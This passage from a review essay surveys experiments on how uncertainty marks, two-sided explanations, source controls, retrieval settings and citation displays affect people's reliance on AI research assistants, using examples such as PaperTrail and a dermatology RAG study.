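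Marking uncertainty in an answer can also make people more accepting of it. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty token by token increased agreement with the AI without helping people detect errors. Marking the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. Li and Aral's coloured highlighting had lowered trust, so the effect seems to depend on how the marks are designed. An astronomer who sees one number in red may reasonably conclude that the others are safe to use, but this is true only if most errors are marked.

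### Arguing both sides

An explanation that argues for one conclusion tends to make people accept it, as the experiment with the fictional system Theta showed. Presenting the opposing case too could help if the argument for the wrong side is visibly weaker. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 online workers, who each judged 20 claims that other people had written to fool readers. The evidence shown varied by group, and GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations in July and August 2023 from retrieved Wikipedia passages.

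| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Presenting both sides undid the harm from wrong explanations but also much of the benefit of right ones. The one-sided explanations were right about 78% of claims. At that rate, people who saw both sides would be right about 69% of the time. Si and colleagues report 74% for people who saw one-sided explanations and 73% for those who saw retrieved passages. Two-sided explanations would do better only if the AI's verdicts were right less than 60% of the time.

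People who saw both sides were not given the AI's verdict on which was right, and part of the loss may have come from that rather than from the opposing argument. An assistant could present both sides and still give a verdict, but this experiment did not test that.

One example shows why the two explanations are hard to compare. A false claim put the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. The explanation against the claim correctly placed him fifth, while the one in favour stated that he "ranks third all-time" and named Wikipedia as its source. A reader cannot tell from the two texts which number is invented. The comparison was more informative when the model could not make a case for the wrong side and both explanations supported the same answer. People mentioned this in about 27% of the reasons they gave for their judgments.

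The exact figures deserve little weight because each group had only 16 people and the model was from 2023. A newer model might generate arguments with fewer mistakes for the true side, but it might also generate more persuasive arguments for the false side.

People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation, but they were far less likely to make a mistake when the AI was wrong. With both, they took 2.7 minutes and did not do reliably better than with the passages alone. For an astronomer choosing between two redshift models, a sensible compromise might be to show the passage that best supports each one, so that the astronomer can weigh evidence and not just arguments written by the same AI.

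### Withholding a direct answer

An assistant can also leave the last step to the reader, who then has to engage with the reasoning to get an answer. Bo and colleagues tested this with indirect advice. On law-school questions, the advice supported one option without naming it. When the task was to estimate the number of objects in a jar, the advice explained how to do so but left out the final calculation.

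On the law-school questions, this reduced switches to wrong advice from 56% to 37%. Switches to right advice fell from 66% to 58%, a smaller drop that could be due to chance. With the jars, people used the advice less whether or not it was better than their own estimate. The share who moved at all towards a better estimate fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards one that was no better fell from 85% to 57%. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent almost twice as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice. Many apparently decided that the answer was not worth the arithmetic, as we would expect from the reasoning about the effort of checking.

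The step left to the reader therefore has to be small and relevant to the likely error. When AquiLLM gave a 2.4-fold gap in bias that should have been 1.2-fold, it could have shown the two bias figures with their sources and let the astronomer divide one by the other. But the division would not reveal an error in the figures themselves.

A system could instead give no answer when it does not know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied what happens when it answers anyway. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got these questions wrong.

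In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically for half of the participants. Without it, and with no money at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the time, were right 27% of the time and were wrong about 38% of the time. With it, they declined 1% of the time, were right 7% of the time and were wrong about 92% of the time. Some people must have answered incorrectly when they would have been right on their own.

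The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* popularised a different set of figures: "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All of these figures are in the paper, but they describe different groups of people. The "I don't know" rates come from the second experiment and the confidence ratings from the third, where people without AI answered "I don't know" only 17% of the time. The accuracy figures combine several experiments.

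Small incentives helped a little. In the last experiment, when a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, people who saw the AI's answer declined to answer 7% of the time and were right 14% of the time. They still did much worse than people without AI, who declined 39% of the time and were right 27% of the time.

These experiments compared having an answer with not having one, so they did not test whether a hedge would have helped. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. Several leading models answered most of the same film questions correctly, so an assistant that refused to answer them would have been less useful. Still, the results suggest that a scientist should not have to provide all the caution herself. If the retrieved papers do not contain the scatter value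 she asked for, the assistant can leave the question open by saying so, rather than offering a guess that she may take as settling it.

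## Tests of user controls: choosing sources and changing settings

User controls let scientists change what goes into an answer, whereas with citations, hedges and highlighting they can only judge an answer the assistant has already written. They can pin or remove a paper, add their own, or adjust settings such as temperature and the number of passages retrieved. Researchers who have tried such controls like them and report more trust in the results. It is much less clear whether controls help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, because the studies did not measure this.

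### What happens when a user changes the sources

When the astronomer removes a paper, the system filters out its passages before the next search or drops them from the ranked list. Passages that had just missed the cutoff may take their places, so removing one paper can also bring in material she has not seen. When she pins a paper, the system includes its passages whatever their rank, and if it has room for only a fixed number, it leaves out others. If she uploads a paper, the system first has to cut it into passages and embed them, and even then a search may not find it unless she also pins it.

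The language model then writes a new answer from the new passages rather than editing the old one, so sentences unrelated to the change may also come out differently. The removed paper can still influence the new answer, because the model may have learned its findings in training or may repeat them from the earlier answer if that is still in the conversation.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FootprintRAG*, built a system in which researchers edit the evidence before the model writes anything. They see the passages that the reranker kept, those it dropped, and suggestions from the rest of the collection. The system ranks the suggestions by

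Score = α × association + β × source diversity + γ × relevance

Users can adjust the weights given to relevance, association and source diversity. Relevance is how well a passage matches the query, and association is its average similarity to the retrieved passages that an AI model has rated as useful. Source diversity is 1 ÷ (1 + the number of passages already in use from the same paper), so a passage gets 1 if its paper is unused and 0.25 if three passages from that paper are in use.

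Liu and colleagues tried the system on 48 atmospheric science papers, asking how volatile organic compounds affect air quality. They removed general definitions, added passages about satellite measurements of formaldehyde, and regenerated the summary. It changed from describing general chemistry to explaining how satellite data can improve emissions estimates and so reduce errors in air-quality models. The new version is more specific, but it also answers a somewhat different question, so users who edit the sources partly decide what the answer is about. Liu and colleagues do not report checking whether the new version was more accurate.

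### Finding out which paper an answer depends on

Suppose the assistant finds six papers and concludes that redshift model A has lower bias than model B. An astronomer removes one paper, regenerates the answer, and puts the paper back before removing the next. If the conclusion changes only when she removes paper 3, it probably depends on that paper, so she knows to read it first. A citation cannot show this dependence, because the model may have added it after writing the sentence.

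The conclusion might also have changed by chance. Say she starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that it depends on paper 3. If it does, removing the paper changes the conclusion 90% of the time. If it does not, the conclusion still changes 20% of the time through random variation. Then

P(depends on paper 3, given a change) = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

If random variation changed the conclusion only 2% of the time, the figure would be 95%. She can estimate this variation by regenerating the answer several times without changing anything.

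Removing one paper at a time also misses some kinds of dependence. If papers 3 and 5 report the same faulty measurement, removing either one leaves the other to support the conclusion. She would have to remove both at once, and six papers make 15 pairs. The answer can also change because of the passages that replace the removed ones, so the interface should show both. Dependence on one paper is not necessarily a fault, since it may be the only paper that measured the quantity.

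### Removing the papers that disagree

Suppose four of the six papers favour model A and two favour model B. The astronomer removes those two, and the new answer presents the literature as unanimous, though it could still get a perfect score in a citation audit.

A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose each paper independently has a 70% chance of favouring the better model, and the astronomer has no preference to begin with. Each paper then multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3 in favour of the model it supports:

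All six papers: (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴⁻² ≈ 5.4 to 1, or 84% for model A

The four that agree: (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1, or 97% for model A

The apparent chance of error falls from 16% to 3%, although she has learned nothing new about the models. The lower figure would be reasonable if she had removed the two papers because they used a faulty catalogue. The software cannot distinguish that reason from a dislike of their conclusions, and she may find it hard to do so herself. Scientists already worry that assistants retrieve only one side of a debate, and a user who removes papers because of their conclusions would create the same imbalance herself.

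An interface could reduce the danger by showing a note beside the answer, such as "based on four of six papers; you removed two that favour model B". FootprintRAG has partial safeguards. It puts an orange border around any set of search results that the user has edited. Its diversity score also counts a paper as unused once the user has removed all its passages, which makes other passages from that paper more likely to be suggested. But the border is on the grid of searches, so a co-author who received only the summary would not see it.

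### What temperature changes

A language model writes by giving a score to each possible next token and then picking one at random, with higher scores more likely. Temperature, T, controls how much the scores matter. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

P(option i) = exp(sᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ ÷ T)

Here sᵢ is the score of option i, and the sum runs over all options. Suppose the assistant is about to state how many times more biased one redshift model is than the other. For simplicity, each number is a single token. The assistant gives 2.4 a score of 2, 1.2 a score of 1 and 1.8 a score of 0.

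| Temperature | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Chance that two runs give the same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 51% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 39% |

Lowering the temperature makes the answer more repeatable, and close to zero the model almost always gives 2.4. But it doesn't change which answer is most likely, because every score is divided by the same number. If the sources support 1.2, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halves the chance of getting the right figure. A lower temperature would help only if the model's most likely answer were right.

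A low temperature can also hide variation that might prompt a scientist to check an answer. If an astronomer generated the answer ten times at a temperature of 1, she would see 1.2 in two or three of the answers on average, and might look up the figure. Near zero, she would see 2.4 every time and might mistake the repetition for confirmation. A low temperature is more useful when she removes a paper to see whether the answer depends on it, because chance will cause fewer of the differences between the answers with and without the paper.

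### How many passages to retrieve

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but also gives the model more irrelevant text. Choosing how many to retrieve can therefore be hard, as PaperQA2, a research assistant from the organisation FutureHouse, illustrates. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* that, by default, PaperQA2 takes the 30 passages most similar to the question and has a language model summarise each one and score its relevance. The best summaries then go to the model that writes the answer.

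Researchers tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. It got 66% right and declined to answer 22%, which leaves about 12% wrong. Accuracy rose significantly as the number of passages it ranked went from 1 to 10, but only a little more from 10 to 30.

Skarlinski and colleagues expected that using more summaries for the answer would raise accuracy (right answers out of all questions) and lower precision (right answers out of those attempted). They report the reverse, with 15 summaries giving the best precision and five the best accuracy. Unless this is a reporting mistake or a chance difference, even the developers could not predict the setting's effect, and a scientist using the system would have less information to predict it with.

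The best settings can also depend on the model. Two smaller models gave less accurate answers with the step that scores and summarises passages than without it. A setting that works well may therefore need changing when the provider switches models.

Some tools let users change how the system ranks passages too. Koghee (2026), in *Hands-on Retrieval Insight and Trust in Legal AI*, used RAGFlow, a free system that people can run on their own servers. It combines two measures of how well a passage fits the question:

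Passage score = (1 − w) × keyword overlap + w × similarity of meaning

The weight on meaning, w, is 0.3 by default, and word overlap gets the rest. Suppose the astronomer asks about "bias". One passage repeats the word but does not give the figure she wants, and it scores 0.8 for overlap and 0.4 for meaning. Another gives the figure but uses the term "systematic offset", and it scores 0.3 for overlap and 0.9 for meaning. At the default weight, the first passage ranks higher, with a total of 0.68 against 0.48. If she raises w to 0.8, the second ranks higher, with 0.78 against 0.48.

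RAGFlow also discards passages that score below a threshold, normally 0.2. A stricter setting does not guarantee better answers. If she raised the threshold to 0.5 to get only the best matches but left the weight unchanged, she would lose the passage she needs.

Other research tools offer different controls. FootprintRAG lets users set the number of search rounds, query variants per round and passages kept for inspection. *TIB AIssistant* (Oelen and Auer, 2025) describes a platform that lets researchers change the tools and stored material each AI assistant uses, but leaves evaluation for later. *QueryExplorer* (Dhole, Bajaj and colleagues, 2024) puts the retrieval settings in a separate tab for people who study search, so that ordinary searchers do not have to deal with them. This separation seems sensible because the effects of such settings are so hard to predict.

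### What the direct tests measured

The closest test of source selection is Liu and colleagues' study of FootprintRAG. Ten graduate students and early-career researchers had 35 minutes to explore 16 papers and produce a summary of how language models can help create genome visualisations. On average, they removed about 11 passages and added 14 to 15, mostly from the system's suggestions. They rarely regenerated the whole summary. Several said that the search results mixed useful evidence with background material and repetition.

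Participants strongly agreed (4.9 out of 5 on average) that confirming the evidence beforehand had increased their trust in the summary. But the wording of the statement suggested that trust had gone up, and nobody used a version without the controls for comparison. Liu and colleagues collected the summaries but do not report scoring their accuracy. Participants may have trusted the summaries more because the evidence was better, or just because they had chosen it themselves.

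Koghee studied retrieval settings instead. Ten law students in the Netherlands received a court judgment on paper and adjusted RAGFlow's weight and threshold settings to try to move the passage containing the answer to the top of the results. Koghee chose the questions so that the students would see the search succeed immediately, succeed after some adjustment, and fail at every setting.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Before | After |
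|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | 2.47 | 3.50 |
| Belief in its accuracy | 2.93 | 2.90 |
| Overall trust | 2.20 | 2.37 |

Only the rise in understanding was statistically significant. Nine students said the experience made them more cautious about RAG systems. Koghee concludes that their trust had become better calibrated. This is plausible because they had watched the search fail, but the study did not measure whether they trusted the system more when it was right. The students also knew which passage they were looking for, which a scientist with a real question usually does not. A scientist could choose the settings using questions she can already answer, then keep those settings for new questions.

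*Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (2025) tested InsightAgent, a system that searches and summarises studies while a user steers it. The researchers took the unfinished review from just before and just after a user stepped in, had the system complete both versions on its own, and asked participants to score them. They compared 50 pairs for each of three types of intervention. Changing the research question, the criteria for including studies or the instructions for summarising them noticeably improved coverage, while steering by chat brought modest gains. This is good evidence that users can improve a review. However, participants scored whole reviews, so the results do not show whether users would have noticed a false finding.

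In *RAGTrace* (2025), participants used a tool to change retrieval settings, prompts or sources, trying to improve a model's answers to general-knowledge questions. They then rated the tool's usability, but these ratings indicate little about reliance.

None of these studies gave scientists a mixture of right and wrong answers and compared which ones they accepted with and without the controls. The studies therefore cannot show whether controls reduce overreliance or, if so, whether they also lead scientists to reject more right answers.

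Design research has not filled the gap. *Un-trusting the Chat* (von Reeken, Salous and Abdenebaoui, 2025) reports a workshop where experts in AI and interface design considered how RAG chatbots could support calibrated trust at work. The experts suggested colour-coded source references, relevance indicators without numbers, and wording that adapts to the system's uncertainty. Leaving out the numbers would make similarity scores harder to misread. But these are proposals for what to display, and von Reeken and colleagues left testing them for later work.

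### Why people accept what they can change

Research on forecasting suggests that people are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can alter its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants earned more for accurate predictions and could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts. Having these options also made predictions more accurate, because more people used the model.

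In a second study, with 816 people, participants chose the model more often when they could adjust it, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 47% of people who could not adjust it, 71% of those who could adjust it by 10 percentiles, and 68% of those who could adjust it by only two. An adjustment of two percentiles can correct little of an average error of 17.5, so the expectation of fixing the model was probably not why people chose it.

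The extra reliance helped participants because the model forecast better than they did. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, although that person was not an expert. Control might therefore make people more willing to use a poor AI research assistant as well as a good one.

Later work supports the main finding but suggests it may not apply to choosing sources. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals. Again, people were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, while charts explaining its logic had no significant effect. Cheng, in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reports that people were less averse to a model if they could choose its training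 algorithm, but not if they could choose its input factors. Pinning a paper is more like choosing an input, so it might increase acceptance less than editing the answer.

Bohlen and colleagues also found weak evidence that users can correct a model's mistakes. Of the 68 people who predicted rentals more accurately than the model, 67 had seen its forecasts. But someone who made small random changes to the forecasts would also sometimes beat the model, especially over only 20 predictions. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people do not always choose the best forecasting model but are often good at avoiding the worst. By analogy, an astronomer may be better at spotting a paper that does not belong than at choosing the best set of papers.

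### Do controls create false confidence?

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match their expectations, they often blamed themselves. Similarly, an astronomer who pinned a paper and saw no change might assume she had worded her question badly, when in fact the system had ignored the pin.

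The placebo effect of controls now looks much smaller. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) showed 762 US adults a Twitter feed with a working popularity slider, a fake slider that shuffled the posts, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the 2018 study. Any benefit seemed limited to people who used a slider, and only 28% of those given the fake one did.

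*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* also reports reassuring results from 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Having a choice between equivalent options rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted. These experiments tested choices between things like lottery tickets, and Hsu and colleagues measured satisfaction with a feed, so neither paper shows how much people would trust a factual answer.

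A fake control would be useful in testing research assistants. Scientists could receive right and wrong answers with no button, a button that removes sources, or a button that appears to remove a source but regenerates the answer from the same passages. If scientists accepted more wrong answers with either button than with none, the feeling of control would be a likely cause. If they did so only with the working button, the more likely cause would be the changes it made to the answers.

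I think the second possibility is more serious. A working button for removing sources can produce a fluent, well-cited answer that matches what the user already believed, while a fake slider only shuffles the posts. The evidence that placebo effects are small does not address this danger.

The argument for giving experts control is still strong, because they often know things the system does not. An astronomer may know that two papers share a dataset, that a third has been superseded, or that the search missed an important one. Adding the missing paper fixes an omission that even careful reading of the displayed sources would not. Adding sources is also usually safer than removing them, because it gives the system more evidence to use, although someone who adds only papers they agree with will get a one-sided answer too.

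To use the controls as a test, a scientist should decide which papers qualify before she sees which conclusion they support, as researchers do when they set the inclusion criteria for a systematic review. She should also keep the original answer for comparison. If removing a paper changes the conclusion, she has a reason to read that paper, whichever answer she prefers.

If regenerating and reading each answer takes a minute, removing six papers one by one takes six minutes. In the earlier example, where 20% of answers were wrong and each uncaught error wasted an hour, a six-minute test would have to catch at least half of the errors to make up for the time it takes. Opening the cited paper is a quicker way to check a single number. Removing papers makes more sense for checking a broad conclusion, where she would otherwise have to read all six.

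## Experiments with scientists and other experts

Scientists can compare an AI's answer with what they already know, which should make them harder to mislead than the public, but experiments with experts only partly support this. Experienced clinicians are less likely than novices to accept wrong advice, but they still accept a lot of it, especially when a source seems to support it. In the most detailed test with researchers, a finer-grained source display lowered their trust in the AI but did not detectably change how much of its text they kept.

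### How PaperTrail compares an answer with its papers

That test appears in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interface of the same name. The interface breaks the papers and the answer into single claims and compares the two lists. This can reveal claims in the answer that lack support and claims in the papers that the answer left out.

The system does most of its work on the papers before anyone asks a question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through each paper paragraph by paragraph and lists the claims. Each claim must be a single, checkable statement that makes sense on its own. For example, "Model A has low bias for bright galaxies and runs faster than model B" would become two claims. The system then collects similar sentences from the paper, and the sentences around them, as possible evidence for each claim.

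When a user asks a question, Gemini writes an answer of up to 300 words from the full papers and then splits it into claims. The system selects the paper claims relevant to the question, and Gemini pairs them with claims in the answer that make the same assertion, even in different words. Matched paper claims appear on teal cards, and unmatched ones appear on red cards under the heading "Claims omitted from answer". A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers. The system also flags evidence in the answer that is not similar enough to any evidence it selected from the papers.

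If an astronomer asks which redshift model has the lowest bias and the answer compares only models A and B, a red card could show her that one of the papers reports a lower bias for model C. Unlike the display that Łajewska and Balog tested, PaperTrail checks for omissions automatically, but it cannot reveal papers missing from the collection.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues used two sets of 50 texts to test how well the system extracts claims. Recall was the share of the listed claims that the system found, and precision was the share of the system's claims that were on the list.

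| Texts | Who listed the claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs from research papers | An older AI model | 69% | 62% |
| Biomedical abstracts | People | 63% | 88% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because the system often found valid claims that the lists did not include. The recall of 62% may also be partly due to a poor list. However, the test did not cover the matching step, which determines whether a card is red or teal.

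Missed claims could cause many false alarms. Suppose the papers support 80 of 100 claims in a set of answers, and the system has extracted 75% of the paper claims behind those 80, midway between the two recall figures. Even with perfect matching, the system would flag 20 supported claims along with the 20 unsupported ones, so half of its warnings would be false. The problem may be smaller in practice, since papers often repeat their main claims. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot easily tell whether a warning comes from an error in the answer or a gap in the extracted claims.

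### Less trust, but similar editing

The participants were 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, nearly all with a master's degree or doctorate. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words, both written by Gemini. One compared four papers on Mars exploration. The other defended one of those papers against likely criticism, as if the participant had written it. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other.

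The simpler interface also showed sources. Clicking on a sentence in an answer displayed its source passage word for word. The experiment therefore compared two ways of displaying sources and did not test what happens when experts have no sources.

| Average | Source passages | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
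| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.14 |

Trust and usability fell by more than chance would easily explain. The other differences could well be accidental.

Reliance in this experiment means how much of the draft people kept:

Reliance = 1 − (number of word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. Before counting these edits, software reduces words to their basic forms and removes common words such as "the" and "has".

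For example, the AI might write "The new model has 2.4 times the bias" when the correct figure is 1.2. Five words remain for counting: new, model, 2.4, time and bias. If the astronomer corrects the number, she changes one of the five words, and her reliance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If she instead writes "The latest model shows 2.4 times the offset", she makes three edits and the text now has six counted words, so her reliance is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Her measured reliance is therefore lower when she rewords the sentence and leaves the error in than when she corrects the error.

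Important corrections could also barely change the reliance score. If the measure counts 180 words in a draft, fixing five wrong numbers lowers reliance only from 1 to 0.97. The averages of 0.73 and 0.75 mean that people changed about a quarter of the counted words with either interface, but those changes could have been corrections or just style edits. Individual scores also varied so much that, by a rough calculation, the study could easily have missed an average change of 0.1.

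### Was the lower trust justified?

Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess whether the edited texts were accurate, so the experiment cannot show that PaperTrail improved participants' judgment or made their trust better calibrated.

Participants may have lost more trust in the AI than its answers warranted. A 300-word answer cannot include every relevant claim from four papers of 11 to 16 pages each, so even a good answer could produce many red cards. People may also have rated the AI lower because they disliked the interface. Although the trust questionnaire asked only about the AI, trust was closely correlated with usability for both interfaces (0.74 and 0.73), and both ratings fell by about half a point with PaperTrail. One participant called PaperTrail "cluttered" on a small laptop screen.

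The conditions made careful checking difficult. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and new questions took around 90 seconds to answer, although ready-made questions came with instant answers. More than half complained about the lack of time. One wrote that they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Martin-Boyle and colleagues had also excluded anyone who knew the papers well, because they would have had an unfair advantage. This made the comparison fairer but removed much of the knowledge that scientists would use to spot errors in their own field.

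Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, without looking at their trust or reliance scores. Some had finished each task in under ten minutes without using the interface, some had typed gibberish, and others said slow responses had kept them from engaging. Excluding them was reasonable, but people who rush through a task without checking anything are a large part of the problem that source displays are meant to solve. Including them might have raised average reliance.

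Everyone also edited the comparison first and the defence second. The researchers balanced which interface people used first, so task order should not favour either interface. But the exclusions could have upset that balance, in which case any difference between the tasks would affect the measured difference between the interfaces.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three reasons why trust fell but reliance did not:

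- Learning a complicated interface may have taken attention away from editing.
- People may have trusted PaperTrail to alert them to problems, even though they trusted the AI less.
- The interface may have made some people more trusting and others less, so that their effects on the average cancelled out.

Reliance and clicks varied more from person to person with PaperTrail than with the simpler interface, which gives the last explanation a little support. The researchers also point out that people rarely learn whether their edits improved a text, so they have little chance to find out when they should act on their doubts.

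The two results may not conflict. The questionnaire measured trust in the AI in general, while the amount of editing depended on a particular draft. Someone can distrust a model and still think most of a draft is fine. One participant made no edits but asked questions to "verify the accuracy of the responses". If the responses were accurate, the participant was right to leave the text alone, yet they would get the same reliance score as someone who had not read the draft.

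Conversely, in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, behaviour seemed to change while trust hardly did. A better test of PaperTrail would be to plant known errors in the drafts, then count how many errors people remove and how many correct statements they spoil.

### Highlighted passages and confidence labels

Showing experts more about sources can increase their trust. In *Exploring Trust and Transparency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Domain Experts*, Ravi and Sindhgatta (2025) had 50 financial professionals try a RAG tool that labelled its confidence as low, medium or high. The labels alone did not reliably raise trust (p = 0.080). Adding highlights to the document passages the tool had used did raise it (p = 0.0036), and participants also said they understood the system better.

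Ravi concludes that highlighting works better than confidence labels. That may be true, but the two p-values do not establish it, because a smaller p-value is stronger evidence that some effect exists and does not mean that the effect is larger. The trust result also comes from highlights and labels together, so it does not isolate the effect of the highlights.

The contrast with PaperTrail could easily be due to what each display emphasises. Highlighting shows people the text behind an answer, which usually looks reassuring, while PaperTrail also draws attention to what is missing. The studies also used different baselines, since the NASA researchers could already see source passages in the simpler interface. Neither study measured whether experts accepted more right answers or fewer wrong ones.

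Of the 50 financial professionals, 27 valued being able to ask further questions about a particular report, and 15 wanted control over the sources, for example by making a shortlist of reports they trusted.

In *Fact or Fiction?*, an online experiment with 97 people, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2025) found that explanations based on facts or analogies made participants better at spotting confabulations, which are plausible but false statements by an AI. Participants who saw explanations also needed more time and mental effort than those who didn't. Even a motivated scientist with 20 minutes to edit a draft about unfamiliar papers might not make that effort.

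### Finance staff who almost stopped editing

Experts may also check less as they get used to a system. Sobha (2024) studied this at the Dutch Ministry of Finance for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Efficacy and User Reliance on RAG Model Outputs*. Five employees used a RAG chatbot to summarise or compare policy documents, chose the answer they liked best, and edited it until they were satisfied. They repeated the task four weeks later and could use the chatbot in between.

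| Average for six texts | First session | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Edits as a share of the text's length | 6% | 1% |
| Minutes spent | 40 | 13 |
| Messages exchanged | 13 | 16 |

The drop in editing was statistically significant (p = 0.035), and Sobha concludes that reliance grows with experience. That is plausible, but there are other good explanations. By the second session, people had already done the same task with the same documents, so they may have been bored or known what to ask for. A software fault in the first session also let people start chatting before the system had finished processing their documents, and the chatbot then could not find the relevant passages. Sobha fixed this before the second session, so the later answers may have needed less editing.

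However, the nearly unedited texts from the second session may have needed more editing. Other participants rated them and texts that staff had written without AI on seven-point scales. The AI-assisted texts scored higher for structure (6.6 against 5.4) but lower for accuracy (5.6 against 6.4) and completeness (3.4 against 5.4). None of these differences was statistically reliable, because the comparison covered only five sets of documents. The large gap in completeness is still worrying, because readers may not notice what a well-structured summary leaves out.

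The employees had doubts about the chatbot. One said of its summaries that "it is precisely the details which make me distrustful". Several said it was much faster than a person, even if its quality was lower, which may explain why they accepted text they considered imperfect.

### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

The best evidence on how experts use sources comes from medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a RAG system called CORA with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

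Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The improvement could be partly due to having a second look at the question, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. What physicians did when they disagreed with CORA depended strongly on whether they thought its sources supported it:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
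| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer if they thought the sources didn't support it, but usually gave up a correct answer for it if they thought the sources did. Many participants in experiments with the public never opened a source, but these physicians had to judge every source, with the relevant sentences highlighted. Getting experts to read the sources is therefore not enough to prevent overreliance.

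It was still reasonable for them to take the sources into account. When they accepted advice that seemed supported, they corrected 93 wrong answers and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. Rejecting advice that seemed unsupported preserved 23 right answers, but it also left 33 wrong answers that the advice would have corrected.

The study also provides real figures for the earlier Bayes example, which assumed that sources support 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. For 192 questions, three physicians rated the sources, and the majority decided whether any source supported CORA's answer. The published percentages imply that sources seemed to support 143 of 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of 24 wrong ones (46%). Then

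P(right, given support) = 143 ÷ (143 + 11) ≈ 93%

P(right, given no support) = 25 ÷ (25 + 13) ≈ 66%

CORA answered 87.5% of these questions correctly, so apparent support added only a little evidence that an answer was right. A lack of support was a more useful sign of error, but most unsupported answers were also right.

Chanda and colleagues argue that displaying citations made wrong answers look well grounded. The results are consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who had already accepted the answer may have judged its sources more generously. Some questions may also have been confusing enough to mislead the physician, CORA and anyone reading the sources. The most worrying figure, 8 of 23, is based on very few decisions.

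Chanda and colleagues propose that interfaces indicate whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject. This seems sensible either way, because a passage about the right disease and drug may not contain the fact needed to answer the question. The astronomer could similarly see a warning that a passage discusses the right redshift model but does not give its bias.

### Planted errors and different explanations

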